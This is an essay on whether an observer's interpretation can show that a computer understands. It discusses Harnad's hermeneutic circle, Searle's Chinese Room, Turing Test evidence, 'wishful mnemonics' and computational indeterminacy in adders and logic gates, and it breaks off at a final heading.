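# Can an observer's interpretation show that a computer understands? The hermeneutic circle in the interpretation of computational systems

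## Symbols, interpretations and the dispute of 1990

A digital computer turns patterns of voltage into other patterns of voltage. People read those patterns as sums, chess moves, payrolls and, when the program produces text, conversation. Such a reading is an interpretation, which maps a system's tokens and states to the things someone takes them to stand for. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether a good enough interpretation can show that the machine understands, in the sense that its symbols mean something to the machine itself as well as to its users.

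In 1990 Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, argued that an observer's interpretation cannot show that a computer understands. In *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*, a reply to the computer scientist Michael Dyer, Harnad (1990) held that all such interpretations come from the interpreter, so one cannot confirm another. Dyer, the philosopher Eric Dietrich and several others disagreed, and the dispute lasted for years. Most of it depends on the technical notion of a symbol system.

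### What a symbol system is

Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of physical tokens and rules for manipulating them. The tokens may be scratches on paper, holes in a tape or the states of switches, and the rules depend only on the tokens' shapes. The tokens and manipulations together must also have a systematic interpretation.

A toy example helps. Take a strip of paper carrying two kinds of mark, `/` and `#`, and a card with these rules:

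1. Wherever `#/` occurs, replace it with `/#`.
2. If `#` is the last mark on the strip, erase it.
3. If the strip has no `#` on it, stop.

Someone who starts with `//#///` and follows the card will write `///#//`, then `////#/`, then `/////#`, and finally `/////`. Nothing on the card refers to numbers, and a child who can't count could follow it. Yet anyone who has kept a tally will see how to read the strip. A row of strokes stands for that many things, `#` stands for "together with", and the result is that two together with three make five.

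The interpretation also fits the intermediate steps, which come out as three together with two, four together with one, and five together with nothing. It fits every other possible starting strip too, including strips with several `#` marks. Calling the interpretation "systematic" means that it fits all these cases. Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation*, requires that the whole system make sense "in whole and in part", from single symbols up to strings of formulas. This requirement rules out reading `#` as "minus", because the same run would then come out as two minus three equals five, which is false. Harnad adds that it is easy to invent arbitrary marks and perfectly regular rules for them, and that nothing guarantees that any sensible reading of the result exists.

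Many things that seem to follow rules fail the definition, which Harnad (1990) sets out in eight clauses in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. His example is a thermostat. It can be described as following the rule that the furnace goes on below 70 degrees and off above 70, but no part of it contains that rule as a string of tokens that someone could take apart and recombine. It behaves in accordance with a rule without following one, a distinction Harnad credits to Wittgenstein. It is less clear how strictly to apply this requirement. In a footnote, Harnad reports Paul Kube's worry that requiring written-out rules may exclude some Turing machines, the idealised tape-reading devices that mathematicians use to define computation. Harnad's own 1994 description of a Turing machine includes no written rules. The machine is built so that its present state and the symbol under its head determine what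 it does next.

The shapes of the tokens are arbitrary. If beads replaced the strokes, a coin replaced the `#`, and the card were amended to match, the computation would be the same. Computer scientists call this implementation-independence. A program specifies which steps follow which, but not what the system carrying them out is made of. Any physical system whose causal steps realise the program implements it.

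### Computationalism, the Turing Test and other minds

Computationalism is the thesis that thinking is computing, so that anything running the right program thinks. Dietrich (2000), in *Mechanistic Forces of Darkness*, defends it as the claim that cognition consists in executing computable functions over representations, and ends his definition with "Period." Dyer (1993), in *Computationalism, Neural Networks and Minds, Analog or Otherwise*, offers the working hypothesis that mind comes from the way matter is organised, whatever kind of matter it is. Harnad rejects computationalism but concedes that it had a good deal going for it. Symbol systems can compute just about anything, and programs could already do a number of things that had once required a person. The thesis also offered a way to dissolve an old puzzle. Even given a complete physical account of a toothache, most people have trouble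 seeing why that physical activity should be the feeling. If a mental state is related to the brain as a program is to its hardware, this difficulty is to be expected.

Computationalists needed a way to tell when a program was the right one, and many of them took it from Alan Turing, who had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if nobody could tell its written conversation from a person's. In the Turing Test (TT) only symbols go in and only symbols come out, so the candidate's looks cannot count against it. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, sets the bar high. The candidate must do whatever a human pen-pal can do, with anyone, for a lifetime if necessary, and fooling a few people for an evening does not count. Nor does a pass guarantee a mind. On Harnad's formulation, the computationalist claims only that no stronger empirical test for one exists. (Harnad's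 own Total Turing Test, or TTT, adds the handling of real objects by a robot.)

Tests for a mind are needed because nobody can observe directly whether anything else has one. This is the other-minds problem. Each person is sure only of their own mind and infers the rest from likeness: other people look, act and talk as I do, so presumably they also think and feel as I do. This inference causes little trouble among people, but a machine resembles us only in part, and someone has to decide which respects matter. Turing chose conversation. Harnad points out that nobody can be certain that something else lacks a mind either. Strictly, one would have to be a teacup to rule out that it has one.

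### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment to attack computationalism, which he called "strong AI". He started from programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale. Someone gives such a program a short story in which a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program prints the answer that a person would give. It can do this, although the story never says, because the programmers have supplied it with information about what usually happens in restaurants. According to strong AI, the machine literally understands the story, and the program explains how people understand stories.

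Searle imagines himself in the machine's place, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and doubts that he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first, and a third, with rules for which characters to hand back in response. All the rules identify characters by shape alone. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the three batches a "script", a "story" and "questions", the characters he returns "answers", and the English rules "the program".

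Suppose that he becomes so quick, and the programmers so skilful, that his answers match those of a native speaker. The people outside also pass him stories in English, and he answers questions about those too. Both sets of answers look equally good to the people outside, but he understands the English stories and not one word of the Chinese ones. Searle reasons that he has everything the program could give a computer and still does not understand Chinese, so a computer running the same program does not understand it either, at least not by virtue of running the program.

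In a second version, Searle memorises the rules and the stock of characters and does all the work in his head, so he no longer needs the room. The whole system is now inside him, with no ledger or scratch paper left outside to count as part of it, and he still understands no Chinese. Harnad and his opponents argue mostly about this version because one person implements the whole program and can also report, in English, on what he understands.

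The story relies on implementation-independence. If running the program were enough for a computer to understand, it would be enough for Searle too. The story also distinguishes two ways a symbol can have meaning. The Chinese characters are about hamburgers for the people outside, who supply that meaning by reading them. Searle calls this kind of meaning "derived" and the meaning a thought has for the person thinking it "intrinsic". On his account, everyday talk about machines relies on derived meaning. People say that an adding machine knows how to add because they built it for their own purposes, which he considers harmless unless someone takes it literally.

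### Two hermeneutic circles

Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, and it developed around scripture, law and ancient literature. Its best-known problem is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader understands the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through the parts. Someone who opens an old letter at the words "the bank gave way in the night" cannot tell from that line whether the writer lost his savings or his riverside field. The rest of the letter will show which, but each of its lines needs interpreting too. In practice readers guess, read on and revise. If the next page mentions two drowned cows, they drop the idea that the writer lost his savings. The circle is awkward but workable, because the text existed before the reader and rules out some guesses.

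Harnad uses the phrase for something worse, which he compares to reading tea leaves. A fortune-teller sees a journey in the cup. When asked for her grounds, she points out a ship, and when asked about the ship, she points out a harbour. She answers each challenge with more of the same interpretation, as if it were "answerable only to itself". Harnad also calls this the hermeneutic hall of mirrors. *Against Computational Hermeneutics* (Harnad, 1990), his reply to Dietrich the same year, adds examples from religion, psychoanalysis and astrology: the communion wafer and the body of Christ, the finger in a dream and its Freudian meaning, the position of the stars and the money supposedly coming your way. To a nonbeliever, the link in each pair is plainly arbitrary. Harnad thinks it is no less arbitrary to go from a computer's symbols to a mind, and that people miss this because words like "knows"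 and "decides" already carry a mental meaning.

The comparison with tea leaves is not quite fair, as Harnad partly grants. Nobody can interpret tea leaves systematically, whereas a symbol system must have a systematic interpretation to count as one. A computer is in that respect more like the old letter. The strip of strokes cannot be read as subtraction, much as the letter cannot be read as being about savings once the drowned cows are mentioned. Harnad thinks this only makes the trap harder to notice, because an interpretation that fits will keep fitting however far anyone extends it.

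### From 1980 to 1993

Searle's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints commentaries alongside its main papers. Harnad, then its editor, recalls that he thought little of the manuscript, but it drew twenty-seven commentaries in its first round and became the most influential article the journal had published. Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist, even defined cognitive science as the continuing effort to prove Searle wrong.

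As umpire, Harnad could not join the debate, so he published his own critique elsewhere in 1989. He meant to attack Searle, arguing that Searle was right that a running program could not be the whole of an understanding system, but wrong to deny that it could be a part of one. Meanwhile, on the Usenet discussion group comp.ai, he met so many bad objections to Searle that he spent his time rebutting them. When he finally pressed Searle to read the critique, Searle wrote back that they agreed on the essential point and asked why Harnad did not say so.

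The exchanges with Dyer and Dietrich followed in 1990. Dyer named both Searle and Harnad in the title of his article, and Harnad's reply introduced the hermeneutic circle in the sense used here. Dietrich had set out his position in "Computationalism", published in the journal *Social Epistemology*. Harnad was one of thirteen contributors to *Responses to computationalism* (Balogh, Beakley et al., 1990) in the same journal.

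Two years later Harnad and Hayes debated the matter electronically with Donald Perlis, another computer scientist, and the philosopher Ned Block. In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), they discussed whether a mind that exists only at the level of a running program is real. Perlis and Hayes both thought that Searle's argument failed, but their reasons contradicted each other. All four were discussing an imaginary machine because, as Harnad remarked at the time, no symbol system of Turing Test scale existed yet.

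In 1993 the journal *Think* devoted most of a special issue to Harnad's *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets* (1993) and commentaries on it, including one by Dyer. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to their objects through sensors and learning networks. In his commentary, *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) agreed with Harnad that the Chinese Room argument had refuted strong AI, but agreed with little else he said. Boyle (1993), in *Transduction and Degree of Grounding*, liked the general idea but doubted that sensors in themselves could distinguish systems capable of cognition. In *Harnad responds*, Harnad repeated his warning to Dyer about the hermeneutic circle. He wrote that a program simulating a pen-pal and a program simulating the planets both manipulate meaningless symbols, but that people are tempted to think otherwise only about the pen-pal.

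## The argument that interpretations cannot confirm one another

Harnad's warning to Dyer about the pen-pal and the planets depends on an argument that he never set out step by step. Its parts lie scattered through his two commentaries of 1990, among the jokes and rebuttals. Put together, they come to this:

1. Every symbol system has a systematic interpretation, because anything without one is not a symbol system.
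2. The interpretation is no part of the system. Somebody outside supplies it.
3. Once an interpretation is systematic, every further reading that uses it will agree with the earlier ones.
4. Whether a system has a mind is a matter of fact, and the fact does not depend on how anyone reads the system.
5. So agreement among the readings does not settle whether the system has a mind.

Suppose a program exchanges letters with people about gardening. Its memory holds the line `ATE(SLUGS, LETTUCE)`, and an observer says that the program believes slugs ate the lettuce. A sceptic asks why this counts as believing. The observer finds another line, `GOAL(TRAP, SLUGS)`, and replies that the program also wants to trap the slugs, as anyone with that belief would. When the program then prints a sentence recommending a saucer of beer as a trap, the observer takes this as further proof. But the observer has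 interpreted all three strings using the same assignment of meanings, which the sceptic doubted from the start. Harnad made this objection to Dyer. He also argues that it doesn't help to say the program holds its belief unconsciously, because, until someone shows otherwise, only things with conscious minds have unconscious mental processes.

An analyst does the same when he interprets one object in a dream by a Freudian code and then cites a second object, interpreted by the same code, as support. Astrology, by contrast, allows an independent check. If an astrologer predicts that a client will come into money, the client can look at her bank statement, which the astrologer did not write. To get out of the circle, the observer of the gardening program needs a similar check, with a result that could have contradicted the interpretation.

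### What the premises establish

The claim that every symbol system has an interpretation is true by definition, so we can infer very little from it. Someone could read the strip of strokes as tallies, but not as a letter about slugs. Harnad agreed in 1994 that not everything has a systematic interpretation, and that certainly not everything has every possible one. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in *Digital Computers as Red Herrings* that being "systematically interpretable" only looks like a straightforward condition that a system can easily meet.

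Harnad argues that the interpretation comes from outside, because people can follow the rules without it. A child can work the strip without knowing that it adds. In his reply to Dietrich, Harnad remarks that some adults never learn to do mathematics any other way.

That seems right about the interpretation an observer brings, but the symbols may also have a meaning that doesn't come from the observer. When a friend writes that slugs have eaten her lettuces, her reader also uses his own knowledge of English to interpret her words, and she still meant what she wrote. Harnad allows for this when he says that the interpretations of our own symbols cannot depend on someone else's mind. He therefore accepts that a system can have meanings of its own while an outsider reads it, and he needs a further reason for saying that no computer is such a system.

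Further readings will agree only if the interpretation is systematic, and with a physical device someone has to find out whether it is. If two strokes and three strokes had ever left six on the strip, the tally reading would have failed. An observer can therefore learn from early successes that the reading fits. Harnad objects to people who treat continued success as new evidence of a mind. In the abstract of his reply to Dyer, he describes the projected interpretation as coming back "in a spuriously self-confirming way". He thought that the people who interpreted apes as using language had made the same mistake.

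The argument depends mostly on the premise that having a mind is a matter of fact. Harnad thinks each of us has one clear case to start from, because we each know what it is like to think, and the word "thinking" got its meaning from that experience. He allows that the word might turn out to cover a wider natural kind, with human thought as one instance, but scientists would then have to find regularities that held across the whole kind and predicted something worth predicting. In 1990, according to Harnad, nobody had found such regularities, and computationalists were simply declaring that computation qualified. Someone who believes that having a mind consists in bearing the right interpretation will reject the argument because they reject its premise that having a mind is a matter of fact.

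### The simulated plane and the simulated furnace

Harnad defends the premise with two simulations. A computer can simulate an aeroplane in as much detail as anyone likes, with symbols that an engineer can read as altitude, lift and fuel, but the computer does not fly. Another program can simulate a furnace, but the only heat it adds to the room is the heat a computer gives off when running any program. In both cases the symbols change in step with the thing they simulate, so the system can be interpreted as flying or heating. Harnad argues that if a system could think just because it can be interpreted as thinking, the computer simulating an aeroplane would fly for the same reason.

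The examples show that a system can be interpreted as doing X when it does not do X, but they do not show that this is so for every X. In the 1992 symposium by Hayes and colleagues, Hayes asked Harnad whether it was a fantasy to say that his Macintosh was running Word. It plainly was not. Someone has to interpret the voltages to describe the machine as a word processor, but the machine does process words.

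The same people also disagreed about chess. Perlis imagined a person who produces brilliant chess by following rules about pixels and motors rather than pieces and moves, without knowing that he is playing anything. Perlis said nobody would deny that chess was going on. Harnad disagreed, replying that chess needs a player and that a chess program has "nobody home", so it produces only virtual chess.

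The question is whether understanding is more like heating or word processing. Harnad says thinking must be like heating because there is a fact of the matter about whether a system thinks. But there is also a fact of the matter about whether a Macintosh is running Word. The plane and the furnace will persuade people who already think of understanding as a physical process like combustion. A computationalist can accept everything Harnad says about them and still hold that understanding is computational.

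### Evidence, meaning and minds

People on both sides of this dispute often run three conclusions together:

- A system's interpretability is not evidence that it understands.
- The system's symbols have no meaning of their own.
- The system does not understand.

Harnad moves quickly between the two conclusions. In the abstract of his reply to Dyer, he calls the symbols "otherwise intrinsically meaningless", and later in the reply he calls a pure symbol system "mindless". The circle supports at most the conclusion about evidence, because a bad argument for a claim does not make the claim false. A fortune-teller who sees a journey in the tea leaves gives her client no reason to expect one, but the client may still travel. Similarly, the observer of the gardening program has given the sceptic no good reason to think that it understands, but the circle does not show that it doesn't.

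To show that the symbols have no meaning of their own, Harnad must explain where meaning comes from and give a reason to think the machine lacks that source. He argues that symbols get their meaning through grounding, a connection to their objects that does not pass through an interpreter's mind. A critic could accept everything he says about circular readings but reject this account of meaning.

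Harnad tends to treat the question about the symbols and the question about the system as the same question. In a footnote he says that asking whether meaning is intrinsic to a system is just asking whether the system really has a mind. Yet he also says that grounding may not be enough to produce mental states. If so, a robot's symbols could be connected to slugs and lettuces without an interpreter's help, and the robot could still understand nothing. The opposite is also possible. Single letters of the alphabet mean nothing, and someone might hold that a program's tokens also mean nothing singly, while the system they make up understands.

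Harnad bases his claim that the system does not understand on Searle's report, as the man who has memorised the program, that he understands no Chinese. This is a separate argument with its own premises. Harnad uses it as a way out of the circle, and he would hardly need one if the circle had already shown that the machine had no mind.

### What a guaranteed reading is worth

The conclusion about evidence can be put in numbers. The figures here are invented and serve only as an illustration.

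Suppose that 1,000 machines all have a systematic interpretation, but only 100 of them understand. An observer who picks one at random should be 10% confident that it understands. If the observer then discovers that the machine has a systematic interpretation, that confidence should stay at 10%, because the discovery rules out none of the 1,000 machines.

Now suppose there is a test that a machine passes with probability 0.9 if it understands and 0.3 if it does not. On average 90 of the 100 will pass, and so will 270 of the 900. Of the 360 that pass, 90 understand, which is 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

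(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 0.25

The test is informative because a machine that understands is three times as likely to pass it as one that does not. A guaranteed reading is equally likely whether or not the machine understands, so it cannot change the probability that the machine understands, however detailed the reading is.

The observer might next reread the transcript and notice that the machine also seems to remember things, change its mind and realise its mistakes. If any machine that passed would produce a transcript open to those readings, the readings rule out none of the 360. A second, independent test with the same pass rates would rule out some of them.

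| What the observer learns | Machines left that understand | Machines left that do not | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine has a systematic interpretation | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| It passes the test | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| It passes, and the transcript also reads as remembering and realising | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| It passes, and then passes an unconnected second test | 81 | 81 | 50% |

Dyer imagined a program, COUNT, that understood arithmetic. Harnad objected that Dyer had embellished his interpretation of its transcript by calling the program's parts "concepts" and "episodic memory", labels that added nothing to the case for a mind.

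### Whether a pass is guaranteed

In a footnote to his reply to Dietrich, Harnad applies the point to Peano's axioms, the short list of assumptions about zero and the step from each whole number to the next that mathematicians use as a basis for arithmetic. Peano's system can be interpreted as systematically as any other formal system, yet hardly anyone would credit it with a mind. Harnad writes that computationalists who rely on interpretability alone would therefore struggle to say which computations are not cognitive, and why.

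This is a good objection to anyone who relies on interpretability alone, but it also suggests a better argument for computationalists. A symbol system must by definition bear some interpretation, but it need not be able to pass as a pen-pal for a lifetime, as Harnad's version of the Turing Test requires. Peano's axioms and a payroll program can both be interpreted, and neither could pass that test. A machine that passes has done something it might have failed to do, and it may have been more likely to pass if it understood. If so, its passing is evidence of the same kind as the client's bank statement.

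Harnad replies that everyone has already granted that the machine passes the Turing Test. In his reply to Dyer, he says twice that the argument assumes a systematic interpretation from the outset. In the 1992 symposium, he calls success in the Turing Test "our only real premise" and agrees that it is a substantial one, since a stone or a thermostat could not sustain such an interpretation. He objects to inferring that a machine understands from the fact that it can sustain one. He suggests that the machine may be only a symbol system with enough computational power to do so.

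This argument works against an observer who accepts that the machine passed and then presents the coherence of its letters as new evidence, but not against one who cites the pass itself. A footprint under a window is still evidence after the detective and the suspect agree that it is there. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often machines that do not understand would pass. In the illustration, if they passed as often as machines that do understand, 90% of the time, the observer's confidence would stay at 10%. If they passed 1% of the time, it would rise to about 91%.

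Harnad's suggestion about computational power amounts to a guess that the figure is high. He may be right, but the figure does not follow from the definition of a symbol system, and it could not be measured in 1992 because no machine had passed the test.

He also says that exchanges with a pen-pal are completely parasitic on the interpretations people project on them. But reading the letters does not make them make sense, even though a judge has to read them to decide whether they do. A judge will usually notice if they are nonsense.

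Harnad infers that other people have minds partly from what they do, so he cannot easily answer that behaviour is never evidence of a mind. He also told Perlis that he was not offering a proof. Nobody can prove that a stone does not understand Chinese, he said, but we can still conclude on grounds of plausibility that it does not, and almost certainly be right. If plausibility is the standard, a pass that changes how plausible it is that a computer understands must count as some evidence.

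In *Reaping the whirlwind*, a reply to another of Harnad's papers, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) found a conflict between two of Harnad's positions. Harnad recommends the TTT, his robotic version of the Turing Test, as an improvement. Yet he also holds that no behavioural test makes it even probable that something thinks, since the only evidence of consciousness is private experience. If that is right, a robot's ability to see and handle things adds no more evidence than its written conversation did. Harnad admits that the TTT guarantees nothing. But to prefer it as a test for minds, he has to count behaviour as some evidence, and then he needs to explain why a lifetime of conversation counts as none.

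### Taking the labels off

Even if a pass is evidence, observers can easily overrate what a machine has done, because they describe it in words that already imply a mind. To guard against this, Harnad takes an account of how the machine works and replaces the meaningful expressions with "SSSS", his abbreviation of Searle's phrase "squiggle-squiggle, squoggle-squoggle". If a claim about the machine still holds after the change, it did not depend on those expressions. He tried this on a passage by Dietrich about the programming language Lisp.

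The gardening program is another example. "The program believes that slugs ate the lettuce, so it decides to recommend beer" becomes "The program has SSSS on one list, so it copies SSSS′ to another." The second description mentions only a look-up and a copy, with no believing or deciding.

McDermott had proposed much the same remedy in 1976, in a paper called "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". He complained that researchers named their procedures and data after what they hoped these would do, and he called such names "wishful mnemonics". In a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is, until proven innocent, begging the question, and may mislead many people, himself first of all. McDermott says the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can convince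 anyone that it implements some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine, in a short review also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

Mitchell extends the complaint from programs to the tests researchers give them. When programs outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a widely used benchmark, and on similar benchmarks, headlines announced that computers were better than humans at reading. Mitchell objects that the benchmarks covered only very limited versions of the skills in their names. Many also allowed shortcuts, in which a program exploits statistical patterns in the questions without learning the skill. In the invented figures above, a shortcut raises the share of machines that pass without understanding, and that is easy to overlook when the test has "understanding" in its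 name.

McDermott and Harnad draw different lessons from removing the labels. McDermott thinks it shifts the burden of proof, so G0034 might still implement some part of understanding, but someone would have to show this from what the loop does. Harnad concludes that Dietrich's passage, without the labels, describes "pure, meaningless symbol manipulation". He compares it to a page of a technical textbook as it looks to someone who has not learned the terms.

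The comparison weakens his argument, because the terms in the textbook had meanings all along and the newcomer could not see them. After the same substitution, a neurologist's account of a brain would not mention beliefs or decisions either, and nobody would conclude that the person had none. Substitution is a good way to find out how much of a claim rests on vocabulary, but it cannot show that a machine's symbols are meaningless, because it hides any meaning they have from the reader.

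In the symposium Harnad proposed doing the same to the machine's own symbols. If people felt tempted to credit a system with a mind, he recommended encrypting its symbols in a code they did not know, so that the symbols would look to them as Chinese looks to Searle. Observers should then restore meaning only to the extent that the system showed coherent causal connections, of the kind a robot could have, with the objects its symbols supposedly stood for.

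He again uses chess as his example. If someone is given the rules at the ordinary level of pieces and moves, but with every symbol written in Morse code, Chinese or hexadecimal (the base-16 notation that programmers use), that person will have no idea that the game is chess. The computer runs equally well in any of these codes, so the familiar words on its screen are there for the people watching.

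Encrypting the symbols is a sensible precaution against wishful reading, but as a test for understanding it would fail people too. If an experienced gardener wrote letters in a cipher that nobody could break, they would look like noise, even though the gardener would still know about gardening. Encryption also removes whatever evidence a Turing Test might have supplied, because no judge can tell whether an unreadable conversation is sensible. It does preserve the pattern of the symbols, including which ones occur together and which follow which. Harnad saw that someone might eventually work out from this pattern that the hexadecimal game was chess, but he set that question aside as irrelevant.

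## The abacus, the adder and the program that talks about numbers

It is hard to judge whether a program understands gardening, partly because people would disagree about what that involves. Arithmetic is simpler because everyone agrees on what 7 and 5 make. People have used devices to add for thousands of years, and these devices suggest that three abilities are separate: adding, knowing when one is adding, and understanding what numbers are. Someone who has been to school usually has all three, so it is natural to treat them as one.

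### The abacus

On a school abacus each wire holds ten beads. To add 5 to 7, a child starts with seven beads on the right of the bottom wire and pushes three more across, which uses up the beads on that wire. She slides all ten back, pushes one bead across on the wire above, and then pushes the last two across on the bottom wire. One bead on the upper wire and two on the bottom wire means 12.

Physically, an abacus is only wooden beads sliding on wires. The person reading it supplies the rules that beads on the right count, beads on the left do not, and a bead on the upper wire is worth ten. A shopkeeper who treats the bottom wire as tenths can read the same movements as 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

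In his reply to Dyer, Harnad used the abacus as a reminder that a thing can be easy to interpret as adding and still have no "mind for numbers". Few people would disagree. In the 1992 symposium by Hayes and colleagues, Hayes went further. A program can run on many kinds of machine, but it needs a machine to run on, and Hayes said the abacus implements nothing because it is passive. It could run a program only if someone added a motor and a way to sense where the beads were, and that person would then have built a computer.

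Harnad agreed that an abacus on its own isn't an implementation, and neither is an unplugged computer, but he didn't see why it should matter what moves the beads. He imagined an abacus with a single bead that moves only once, which someone interprets as "Life is like a bagel". The bead ends up in the same place whether a finger or a machine pushes it. With enough beads for arithmetic, a person and a machine could go through the same states for years, and an observer could interpret both as adding. The person might quit, but the machine might also break down. Harnad counted the beads and whatever moves them together as the implementation.

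Hayes replied that a person following instructions is the wrong kind of cause. An engineer can explain in purely physical terms why a machine responds to the positions of the beads, but explaining why a person moves them requires saying that she read the instructions, understood them and agreed to follow them. Hayes compared her to someone who reads a novel, thinks hard about life and becomes a monk. The novel did not cause his decision in any ordinary sense. Hayes also imagined a salesman offering a word processor that corrects grammar only when Searle himself runs the program, an arrangement nobody would call an implementation.

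The word processor shows what Hayes was worried about. He wanted computation to explain how a physical thing can handle meaningful symbols, which it cannot do if the explanation relies on a person who already can. That demand is reasonable for a theory of mind, and it matters for whether Searle really implements the program he has memorised. It matters much less for arithmetic. Once the beads show 12, someone who comes into the room later cannot tell, and does not need to know, whether a child or a motor moved them.

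Like the child with the strip of strokes, the child at the abacus may not know that she has added anything. Harnad argues that if people do sums by rote, it does not follow that they have a second personality doing them mindfully. A system that adds can therefore include a person with a mind without anyone in the system knowing that it is adding.

### One circuit, two sums

An electronic adder avoids Hayes's objection because it has no person in it. One such circuit adds two four-digit binary numbers. The columns are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 0011 is 3 and 0101 is 5. Each digit has its own wire, which can be at a high or a low voltage.

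The circuit works from right to left, as children do on paper. Three wires lead into each column: one from each number, and one that brings the carry from the column to the right. Two wires lead out:

- The sum wire goes high if exactly one or all three of the incoming wires are high. Otherwise it goes low.
- The carry wire goes high if at least two of the incoming wires are high. Otherwise it goes low.

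The rightmost column has no neighbour to receive a carry from, so the engineer holds its carry-in wire low.

Suppose the two inputs are LLHH and LHLH, where H means high and L means low. In the rightmost column both input wires are high and the carry-in is low, so the sum wire goes low and the carry wire goes high. In each of the next two columns one input wire is high and so is the carry, which gives the same result. In the leftmost column only the carry is high, so the sum wire goes high and the final carry-out stays low. The output on the four sum wires is HLLL.

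Nothing in that description is a number. Engineers usually read high as 1 and low as 0, but the circuit does not require it, and in some equipment they do the reverse. Here are both readings of the same voltages:

| Wires | Voltages | High read as 1 | Low read as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | LLHH | 0011 = 3 | 1100 = 12 |
| Second input | LHLH | 0101 = 5 | 1010 = 10 |
| Carry-in | L | 0 | 1 |
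| Sum | HLLL | 1000 = 8 | 0111 = 7 |
| Carry-out, worth 16 | L | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 16 + 7 = 23 |

On the usual reading, 3 and 5 make 8, while on the other, 12 and 10 make 23, which is one more than their sum. The second reading gives one too many for every pair of inputs, because swapping the labels turns a four-digit binary number *n* into 15 − *n* and the total *t*, including the carry-out, into 31 − *t*. If the first reader sees *x* and *y* go in and *x* + *y* come out, the second sees *u* = 15 − *x* and *v* = 15 − *y* go in and 31 − (*x* + *y*) come out, which equals *u* + *v* + 1. The first reader can therefore describe the device as an adder and the second can describe it as adding two numbers and then one more, and both descriptions fit every case.

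The extra 1 comes from the carry-in wire, which the second reader reads as always 1. If both readers count that wire as a third input, *c*, they agree that the circuit computes *x* + *y* + *c* but still disagree about which numbers went in.

In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) give a general account of such cases. They list a device's physical inputs and outputs, then label the physical states consistently. If two ways of applying the same labels give functions that disagree on some input, there is no fact about which function the device computes. Their smallest example is a gate with two inputs, whose output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means "true", the gate computes "and". If low means "true", it computes "or", because the output is low whenever at least one input is low. They credit the engineer Ralph Slutz with a similar example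 from about 1950.

A function is self-dual if it stays the same when the labels are swapped. The adder's sum and carry functions are both self-dual. As Fresco and colleagues note, a circuit built entirely from self-dual parts is also self-dual, which is why the two readers agree about *x* + *y* + *c*. Holding the carry-in wire low and then ignoring it brings the indeterminacy back.

Such functions become rare as the number of inputs grows. By the formula Fresco and colleagues give, 4 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs are self-dual, but only 1 in 65,536 of the functions of five inputs are. So we shouldn't expect indeterminacy to fade as devices get bigger. But engineers don't choose functions at random, and the adder is a useful circuit that is self-dual.

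The philosopher Oron Shagrir described a device with three voltage bands. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and in the middle band otherwise. Someone who counts the middle band as high will say that the device computes "or", and someone who counts it as low will say "and". They disagree over where one state ends and the other begins, whereas readers of the simpler gate agree on the two physical states and differ over which to call "true". Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2022), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that philosophers had been treating these two phenomena as one.

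A circuit's behaviour limits how we can interpret it. Fresco and colleagues treat the list of physical inputs and outputs as a scientific hypothesis that measurements can refute, and they reject the idea that every physical system computes everything. The adder's behaviour rules out most interpretations but leaves at least two.

### How a locust multiplies

Fresco and colleagues describe a case in which no person has to choose between the two readings. They begin with a box that combines two voltages, so that 1 volt and 2 volts produce 3 volts. If the voltages stand for numbers directly, the box has computed 1 + 2 = 3. If they stand for base-10 logarithms, it has computed 10 × 100 = 1,000, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. A slide rule multiplies in the same way.

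Locusts have a neurone that helps them escape objects on a collision course with them. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues wanted to know whether it adds or multiplies two quantities, the object's size in the locust's field of view and the speed at which it moves across that field. They found that the branches bringing signals into the neurone compress them roughly logarithmically. The signals then combine, and where the neurone fires, it roughly reverses the logarithm, so the neurone as a whole multiplies. Someone who looked only at the place where the signals combine could describe it as adding or as multiplying, but the steps before and after make it part of a multiplication.

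This is better evidence than the observer of the gardening program had. Gabbiani's group supported their reading of the signals by measuring what the neighbouring parts did, not by adding more readings of the same kind, and the measurements could have contradicted that reading. Fresco and colleagues add that, if brains compute, such mechanisms could have been using one function or another for millennia before theorists existed to label them.

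A pocket calculator's adder has neighbouring parts too. The key marked 3 puts LLHH on the adder's input wires, and the display turns HLLL into the shape 8. Anyone who reads low as 1 has to say that the manufacturer mislabelled the keys. Here, though, what the neighbouring parts mean depends on people, since the shapes 3 and 8 are numerals only because people use them that way.

Fresco and colleagues accept that the neighbouring parts can be indeterminate as well. A scientist may then be able to say only that one part computes multiplication if the parts around it compute certain other functions. The scientist can still learn what a part contributes to a larger mechanism, but it doesn't follow that anything in the mechanism understands arithmetic, and hardly anyone would say that the locust knows what multiplication is because it jumps at the right moment.

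### Addition on a football field

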